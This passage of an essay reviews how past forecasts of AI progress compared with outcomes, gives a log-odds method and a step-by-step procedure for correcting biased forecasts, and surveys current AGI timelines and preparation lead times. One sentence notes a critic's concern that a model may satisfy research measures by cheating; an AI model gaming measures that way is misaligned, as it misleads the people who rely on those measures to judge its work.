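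The overall balance therefore depended on the mix of questions, and with more questions about benchmarks, the forecasts would have looked biased towards caution. The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than the underestimates, because one measure of computing power tracked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines.

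The forecasts in this tournament were generally poor, despite the prize money. Metaculus gives a numerical forecast a score of zero if it is no better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The average score in this tournament was 0.7, compared with about 2.2 for all numerical questions on the site. When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic. The true value was then more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th, though a calibrated forecaster would see four times as many results in the wider range.

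In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine-learning research group at the University of California, Berkeley, asked forecasters to predict the best AI score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics problems on which the best AI system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% for June 2022, but the best system scored 50.3%.

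On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the outcome 67.5%. Two of the four results, including this one, fell outside their 90% prediction intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. Progress in recognising actions in video was slightly faster than forecast. Only one benchmark showed slower progress than forecast, with a score of 66.6% instead of 70.4%. It tested whether a system could still recognise images altered to fool it, and was the only one of the four that measured resistance to attack. Slower progress in resisting attacks, combined with faster progress elsewhere, is bad for safety, though a gap of four points on one test proves little.

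The size of the error on MATH was partly bad luck, because researchers published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. But the forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025, so their forecast would still have been much too slow if the result had come a few weeks later. The small prizes, about $20 per person per question, and the website's limit on how wide an interval people could enter are also weak explanations. Neither affected Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record that Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, yet the group gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one AI reached in 2022.

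The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was larger. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, either superforecasters or experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the AI results as the probability each group had given to the outcome that occurred.

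| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecast for any one benchmark would not be worrying on its own, but all four were wrong in the same direction. Both groups probably made a single mistake, misjudging how fast language models would improve, and the superforecasters were further off.

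The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from technology on both subjects, so their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

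Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change from the current value and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, the result agrees with the energy studies, in which formulas based on past trends were more accurate than experts.

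### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Some forecasters have done well since. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents had found the survey through social media or the site's newsletter, and most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. They were unusually confident of rapid progress. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

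Forecasters' median prediction for FrontierMath was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems scored so that 1 is the level of a human expert, they forecast 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. Their forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks (60%, against an outcome of 72.6%), and too low by a wider margin for Cybench, which uses tasks from hacking competitions (62%, against 82%). Their forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems (88%, against 80.9% for the best system).

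The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only a 30% chance to a rise from medium to high for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that rating too. One such surprise proves little, but the respondents' written explanations suggest a real mistake, because they doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise. Together with the Cybench result, this should worry anyone who prepares for misuse, because the same group was almost exactly right about mathematics and research problems but underestimated progress in hacking and help with weapons.

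People in the survey who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about benchmarks than those who expected such machines later. A forecaster's long-term view is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust their forecasts for next year.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which supplied the Forecasting Research Institute's dates for AGI, has more distinguished members, including leading AI scientists, economists and people in industry. Todd, who joined in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts with events. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most members' forecasts, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard competitive programming problems, Todd forecast 23% at the end of 2026, again well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but AI reached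 53% a year before that date.

The FrontierMath result is hard to attribute to bad luck, because other forecasters foresaw it. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest's respondents, who had few credentials, got the end-of-year score about right. Months later, with more information, most of the panel forecast a lower score for a date a year further off.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast, and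 the other two allowed for at most 24 minutes of further growth in the remaining seven months. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 3.1 hours to 3.5 would take less than three weeks. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October thought this was on track.

By then, superforecasters were no longer the most cautious group. Their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. AI may reach that level before 2028. METR's newer and harder tests suggest a time horizon of a working week for the best models. If that means they complete 40-hour tasks 50% of the time, and success falls with task length as in the b = 1 case, they can already complete tasks of about ten hours 80% of the time.

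Forecasts of revenue have also been too low. In early 2025, the AI Digest's respondents expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by December, but it reached $30.4 billion. The organisers had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, when the actual figure was about $6.4 billion. This explains only a small part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so from the right starting point they would have forecast between $13 billion and $19 billion. Hardly any expected it to grow by a factor of 4.8, as it did.

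The superforecasters on the expert panel later forecast revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Unlike the other forecasts, Todd's own revenue forecast may prove too high.

### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-documented forecast that predicted faster progress than has occurred, because it made dated, numerical predictions that its writers later checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July they raised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary look at newer data. At 65%, a development that the scenario places one year after publication takes about eighteen months to arrive, and at 75% it takes sixteen.

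The clearest overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected increase. The AI Digest's respondents also overestimated progress on this benchmark, and Epoch AI found no convincing reason why it was slow. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected OpenAI's valuation to reach $500 billion in June 2025, but it did so in October. They also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, the speed-up had only reached about the level they had assumed for the start.

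Other parts of the scenario held up. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Todd finds that by September 2026 actual revenue was well above the scenario's figure, with Anthropic earning around $65 billion when the scenario had the largest AI company at $38 billion. The scenario also predicted that assistants for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programmers' work, and its own authors judged that both happened.

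The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the predictions. They averaged within each kind of prediction first, whereas counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The score for time horizons also depends on the baseline. Progress was at 104% of the predicted pace in one version of their model and 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. They put the lower average in the headline, although they were grading their own forecast and had a reason to score it generously.

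Judging forecasters by a single target can mislead in either direction. AI made a fifth of the expected progress on SWE-bench Verified, but on FrontierMath it took about a year to come within three points of the score Todd had expected for 2030, at least four times the forecast pace.

The heads of AI companies have also mostly predicted progress too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that things they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen months. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later AI was writing most of the code on some teams at AI companies, but far less than 90% across the software industry. Elon Musk's forecast was less accurate. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, but at the end of 2025 AI agents still failed at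 much ordinary office work.

Todd calls the leaders only a little too optimistic. That is fair if the error is measured in months, but something promised in six months that arrives in eighteen has taken three times as long as promised. The error looks small because the promises covered short periods, and nobody yet knows whether something promised in five years would be one year late or ten.

Forecasters also expected public concern to grow faster than it did. The AI Digest's respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. About 0.6% did, up from 0.4% a year before. A few respondents had forecast more than 5%, some because they expected AI to disrupt the job market.

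### The wider economy

As of October 2026, AI has had no large effect on national output or employment, as most forecasters expected. Todd, for example, wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably go on much as normal for a while.

This success deserves somewhat less weight because "no large change" is an easy forecast for a large, slow-changing national economy. The no-change rule did well in the 2022 tournament for the same reason. The success still matters for planning because many forecasters whose predictions about mathematics were off by years were right about jobs.

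The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models are becoming impressive as fast as optimists about AI progress predict, but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Epoch AI thinks the results of the AI Digest survey largely fit this pattern, except that revenue grew faster than forecasters expected. Use at work also slightly exceeded expectations. Most of the expert panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and according to Todd the figure was 5.7%. The growth in use and revenue is not yet large enough to show up clearly in national statistics.

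### A million forecasts on every subject

A much broader study, published by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues in *PNAS* in 2026, gives a different picture of forecasts about technology. An earlier version was titled *The knowability of the future*. The study covers about a million forecasts across ten years and twelve subject areas. They come from Metaculus and from three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) quotes the main result that events the platforms gave a p% chance happened about p% of the time.

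That average doesn't show the errors in particular areas. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study, the platforms overestimated the probability of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of election-related events. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when researchers pool all the subjects, as they did in the Metaculus tournament.

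The result for technology and the record on AI benchmarks can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Many market questions are about whether something new will happen before a deadline, such as a company releasing a product, and people probably forget how often such things are delayed. Benchmark questions are about how high a score will go. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts were too low for benchmarks and too high for several other measures. Technology is also a far wider category than AI. The study is no reason to doubt that forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores, but it is a good reason not to assume that a market price is too low just because the event involves AI.

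Decker (2026) points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being informative. If draws are impossible, someone who gives every sports team a 50% chance of winning every match is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will win. Decker prefers the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, while naming the winner with complete certainty and being wrong in one match out of a hundred scores 0.01, despite the overconfidence. Decker found that prediction markets also do well on this measure, consistently beating every other kind of forecast in the comparison except bookmakers' odds on sport.

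In the table below, "too slow" means that events ran ahead of the forecast, and "too fast" means that they fell short of it.

| Group and date of forecast | Target | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers, 2016 | 32 milestones | A median date for each | Six dates too early, six too late by 2023 | Balanced at first; too slow on mathematics |
| About 740 AI researchers, 2022 | The same milestones | A median date for each | Nine reached early by 2023 | Too slow |
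| Metaculus tournament, from 2019 | Benchmark scores | Various | Higher than forecast | Too slow |
| Metaculus tournament, from 2019 | Computing power, research papers | Various | Lower than forecast | Too fast |
| Hypermind forecasters, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Mathematics olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too slow |
| Experts, 2022 | Mathematics olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance | Happened | Too slow |
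| Superforecasters, 2022 | Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | Too fast |
| Experts, 2022 | Carbon dioxide captured from air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Too fast |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
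| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | Annualised revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |
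| Authors of *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Pace of measurable progress | 100% | About 65%, later 75% | Too fast |
| Heads of AI companies | Events promised within six months | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | Too fast |
| Most forecasters, 2025 | GDP and employment by late 2026 | No large effect | No large effect | About right |
| Superforecasters on the expert panel | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
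| Experts on the expert panel, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Almost certainly too slow |
| Four forecasting platforms, over ten years | Technology events of all kinds | Various | Happened less often than forecast | Too fast |

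## Correcting an AI forecast for known errors

Forecasts that underestimated AI capability share a few mistakes, which a planner can look for in a new forecast. Forecasters expected a recent speed-up to fade, drew a straight line through scores that follow a curve, or found an obstacle on one route to a result and overlooked the other routes. Surveys have also produced very late dates simply because of how the organisers worded the question.

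### Expecting a speed-up to fade

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the new pace would last. Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. AI stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were too low.

An error in the assumed doubling time matters more the longer the forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days so far in 2025. Over the 500 days from August 2025 to the end of 2026, the horizon would grow about 5-fold with the 210-day doubling time, 13-fold with the 135-day one, and about 7-fold with one halfway between. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would grow more than 20-fold.

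It often makes sense to expect a slower year after an unusually fast one, because luck contributes to most record results and doesn't reliably repeat. It makes less sense if the cause of the speed-up is known and still present. In March 2025 Todd had argued that the main sources of progress, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing time for each answer, would all keep contributing through 2028. That argument supported the faster trend rather than the halfway numbers.

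A forecaster who can't tell which of the two trends will hold can reasonably put the median halfway between them, but the prediction interval then has to include both. Forecasting a much bigger acceleration can also turn out wrong. Greenblatt had seen fairly strong arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes.

### Reading an S-curve as a straight line

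Benchmark scores usually climb in an S shape. They rise slowly while AI can solve only the easiest tasks, quickly as it becomes able to solve the many tasks of medium difficulty, and slowly again when only the hardest are left. Anyone who extends a straight line from the slow early part will forecast too low.

Suppose a score rises from 5% to 15% in a year. A straight line adds ten points a year, which gives 25% and then 35%. The alternative is to assume equal steps in log-odds. The odds are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

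L = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the score as a fraction, and the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) converts log-odds back to a score. A score of 5% has log-odds of −2.94 and a score of 15% has −1.73, so the log-odds rose by 1.21 over the year. Another rise of the same size would bring them to −0.52, a score of about 37%, and the next would bring them to 0.69, or about 66%.

| Years after the 15% score | Straight line | Equal steps in log-odds | Equal steps, with a ceiling of 92% |
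|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 35% | 66% | 64% |
| 3 | 45% | 87% | 81% |
| 4 | 55% | 96% | 89% |

The straight line takes eight years to reach 95%, and the curve takes four. Todd describes the similar mistake of treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when on a steady trend it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. Simple multiplication works only while scores are low. A score that triples from 5% to 15% would triple again to 45% and then to an impossible 135%. A forecast made in log-odds never exceeds 100%.

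*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses this formula to predict benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a reason for the formula: a score depends on the gap between a model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, so if ability grows steadily, the log-odds of the score do too.

Using the right curve doesn't help a forecast much if the assumed pace is wrong. Todd forecast FrontierMath scores of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which implies that the score's log-odds rise by about 1.1 a year. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the log-odds of the best score rose at about four times that rate.

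The formula also fails in several ordinary situations. One is when a benchmark contains faulty questions, so even a perfect system can't score 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits curves to the best scores over time and finds a ceiling of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Replacing 1 − p in the formula with c − p allows for a ceiling c. The last column of the table includes this change, which hardly matters until the score gets near the ceiling. Fitted ceilings are rough, though, and the same study put the ceiling of one programming benchmark at an impossible 104%.

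The study found that a straight line fitted best for both MATH and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, though the difference was clearer for MATH and too small to mean much for GSM8K. The S-curves in the comparison had four adjustable parameters, which the scoring method penalised, and the study didn't test the simpler log-odds line. Even so, forecasters have reason to check that past scores on a benchmark rose in equal log-odds steps before assuming that future ones will.

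Low scores are also noisy. If a benchmark has 100 questions, a score of 5% means five correct answers, and chance alone can easily move that by two. The same calculation gives 85% after two years if the starting score is 3% instead of 5%, and 49% if it is 7%. On multiple-choice tests with four options, guessing alone scores 25%, which the forecaster has to subtract first.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) warn in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that forecasts from S-curves tend to be very unreliable. The early part of an S-curve looks much the same whether it will level off soon or climb ten times higher. This is less of a problem for benchmarks, whose ceiling is at or a little below 100%, than for revenue or user numbers, whose ceiling nobody knows.

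### Finding one blocked route

Critics can often show that one way of building a technology won't work, but it is a mistake to conclude that the technology will fail, because that happens only if every way fails. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay about this mistake, uses the example of vacuum tubes, which could shrink only so far. Computers kept improving because engineers switched to transistors. If there are five independent ways to reach a result, each with a 20% chance of working, any one of them will probably fail, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

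Forecasts about mathematics probably went wrong in this way. Todd's estimate for famous open problems was low partly because of a suspected gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. That gap may exist. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. But AI solved the problems without these abilities, mostly by persisting and connecting ideas from different areas.

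The critic is right when every route to the technology has the same obstacle, which can be a law of physics or a necessary step with only one known method.

Adopting AI often requires several conditions to be met together. An insurer that wants AI to settle claims may need a change in the law, digital files, a budget and willing managers. If each has an independent 70% chance of being in place by 2028, the chance of having all four is 24%. Planners who have learned to look for other routes to a capability should be slower to assume that adoption has them too.

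### Asking the question another way

Grace's surveys of AI researchers still give very different dates for nearly the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares her 2022 and 2023 results. In 2023 the median year was 2047 for machines to outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the 2022 survey. Framing the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A planner who saw only the 2116 figure would see nothing to prepare for in this lifetime.

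Wording can also exaggerate how much progress experts expect. In 2025 the expert panel considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slowest one, AI could already handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expected less could only choose "slow progress" and would appear to accept that scenario.

When the answers to two versions of a question are decades apart, the planner should use the version closest to the decision at hand and make the prediction interval wide enough to include both answers.

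### A procedure for correcting a forecast

In December 2026, a hypothetical power-grid operator wants to know how AI will score on a hacking benchmark a year later. The best score was 5% in December 2025 and is now 15%. A panel of security experts gives a median forecast of 25% for December 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 18% to 35%. The operator can correct this forecast in five steps.

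1. State exactly what the forecast is about. The operator writes down the benchmark's version, the date, which AI systems count, and what tools and computing budget they may use, since a larger budget can raise the score of an unchanged model. This is a forecast of capability, so it gives no direct answer about the number of attacks.
2. Find out how the same group did on similar targets. Say the panel has forecast five other benchmarks in programming and hacking, and the results were on average 0.6 higher in log-odds than its medians. Adding 0.6 to the log-odds of 25% gives a corrected median of 38%.
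3. Compare the result with a trend extrapolation. Equal steps in log-odds give 37%, which supports the correction. The operator shouldn't add a further correction for the trend, because the panel's past errors probably came from underrating such trends in the first place. If the two figures were far apart, the operator would need to ask what the experts know that the trend leaves out.
4. Widen the interval. If the panel's five past errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, a 90% interval that allows for so small a sample extends about 1.2 on either side of the corrected median. That is a range from 16% to 66%.
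5. Record the result for scoring. The operator saves the panel's forecast, the trend and the corrected forecast, with the reasons for each, and scores all three in December 2027. If corrections keep making the forecasts worse, the operator should stop making them.

The new interval is three times as wide as the panel's but may still be too narrow, because the panel forecast all five benchmarks in the same year, which makes them closer to one test of its judgment than to five. If a group had no forecasting record, the operator would have to use the errors of a similar group and widen the interval further.

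### Why one correction won't do

Raising every AI forecast by the same proportion would have improved most forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue. But it would have made forecasts of public concern worse and turned correct forecasts about national employment into wrong ones.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar split in the work of one forecaster. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the next five years in *What 2026 Looks Like*. He was right about chatbots, AI agents, and models that write notes to themselves as they reason. But he expected much more AI propaganda than there has been, and he wrongly expected the internet to divide into separate ideological camps. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI companies' work by the middle of 2026, but the companies still compete. Nardo argues that this split arises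 because capability follows trends a forecaster can extend, while politics and culture mostly don't.

Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Todd had dealt with both the fading speed-up and the straight line by the end of 2025, and reports better results since. If a forecaster who used to predict half the growth that occurred now doubles every estimate, a planner who doubles it again will prepare for twice the growth that comes. Before correcting a forecast, it is worth checking its date, the reasons behind it and the score of the forecaster's most recent predictions.

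A correction can go out of date within months. *AI 2027* describes AI advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best people at almost everything, during 2027. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace this advance would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power to delay it further. By November they were again forecasting that the decisive speed-up would begin in 2027.

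### Current forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of general AI now range from next year to the second half of the century, partly because people are forecasting different things. The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026. The experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. They gave the assumption itself an 80% chance, which lowers those figures to about 20% and 60%. Quoting only the 2050 median leaves out that 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

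The panel's expectations have risen a little. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members used the ten-level scale of technologies to forecast how important AI would be by 2040. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Individual forecasters have made larger changes to their dates and have reversed direction. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates for AGI later, while Todd moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, the prominent forecasters who revised their dates all moved them earlier. Their definitions of AGI differ, so the direction of these changes is more informative than the dates. But the direction of past changes is a poor guide to the next one, because someone who confidently expects to choose an earlier date next year already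 has a reason to choose it now.

The largest revisions came in November 2026, after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the part of this speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the forecast in *AI 2027*. All of them now think that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, AI will probably become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would choose it over the best human team in the world. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

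Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics persuaded him, because he thinks AI research also depends largely on well-defined problems with checkable answers. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

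Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI research by AI will set off explosive progress in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better software can keep accelerating research when the supply of computing power is fixed. Both think even Erdil's figure is high enough to make a serious plan necessary.

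Others think people are revising too fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research at one company. Most people who expect a long wait doubt the next step, from an automated AI researcher to AI that matches experts in every field, because it may require data from outside AI research. The report provides no evidence about that step. Lifland's group and Patel both relied on the report, so their revisions aren't independent evidence.

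### Whether organisations set the pace

Even with a correct date for AGI, a planner wouldn't know when the world will change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which likens AI to electricity and the internet.

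Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. If discovering a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, AI that cuts discovery to a month reduces the total from twelve years to just over eight. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

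The best reply is that AI research may escape both limits. AI companies adopt their own tools quickly and don't need a regulator's approval for most experiments. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that AI research has plenty of checkable measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters a new video game. Methods that improve one ability often improve others. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models proved useful in many fields. AI that is good only at AI research could therefore produce AI that is good at most things. One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, fairly objects that the hard part is choosing measures that a model can't satisfy by cheating.

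The case for slower effects is strong for jobs, medicine and public services, and so far the lack of any large change in national statistics supports it. The case is much weaker for misuse, because a criminal gang has no procurement rules and doesn't have to retrain a thousand employees before using a new model. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat slow adoption as a reason to wait. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they want institutions to remove some of the delays, for example by making drug testing faster. A long-range forecast therefore needs to include estimates of how quickly laws, trials or budgets will change, as well as how quickly AI will.

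### The measurements behind the forecasts

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) questions the data that all these forecasts rely on. Many forecasters try to relate what a model can do to the computing power used to train it. Costa collected public records for 62 AI systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. None of the 35 open-weight systems, whose files anyone can download, had a METR time horizon. METR also supplied 73% of the measurements in the audit, so any bias in its tasks would affect most of the evidence.

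Changes to a test can also be mistaken for changes in AI. Seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of METR's test, and each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). A doubling time of six months on the old scale would therefore become five months on the new scale for the same AI systems. With only seven systems, this estimate is rough, and the true figure could be close to 1.

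Costa accepts that a trend based on release dates can be useful when compute figures are missing, and doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly addresses the worry about depending on METR by combining many benchmarks on a common scale. This method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, an assumption described in the paper as untrue.

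The record of underestimates holds despite the audit, because the misses on MATH, FrontierMath and revenue didn't depend on METR's tests and were much larger than a 20% change of scale. The audit is a good reason for a planner to widen an interval in both directions, especially when a forecast combines results from two versions of a test, but it is no reason to move the median later.

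## How a late forecast delays preparation

Officials who expect a danger put it on the agenda, ask for a budget, and then set up a programme that eventually delivers a working protection. Each stage has to wait for the one before, so a forecast that places the danger too far off can delay every stage.

### Lead time and forecast error

Suppose a ministry expects AI to become able to disable hospital networks in 2032 (all dates here mean the start of the year). Putting a defence in place takes four years: six months to agree that the problem exists, a year to secure funding, a year to hire and buy equipment, and eighteen months to install and test. The ministry therefore starts in 2028 and finishes in 2032. If AI can disable the networks by 2029, the hospitals are unprotected for three years. If the ministry notices its error in 2027 and starts immediately, it finishes in 2031 and the gap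 shrinks to two years.

The length of the gap is

G = S + L − A

where S is the date work starts, L is the lead time and A is the date the capability arrives. A ministry that times its work to the forecast date F starts at F − L. Putting that into the formula cancels the lead time and leaves G = F − A, which is the forecast error. If nobody notices the mistake, a quick measure therefore leaves the same gap as a slow one. Lead time matters once somebody does notice.

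| Lead time | Planned start | Gap if nobody notices | Gap if the ministry notices in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2030 | 3 years | None |
| 4 years | 2028 | 3 years | 2 years |
| 6 years | 2026 | 3 years | 3 years |

The six-year programme is already under way in 2027, so noticing the error helps only if the ministry can speed the work up. To close the gap completely, the four-year programme would have had to start in 2025. A good forecast at the outset is necessary for slow measures, but it may be enough to keep checking the forecast for quick ones.

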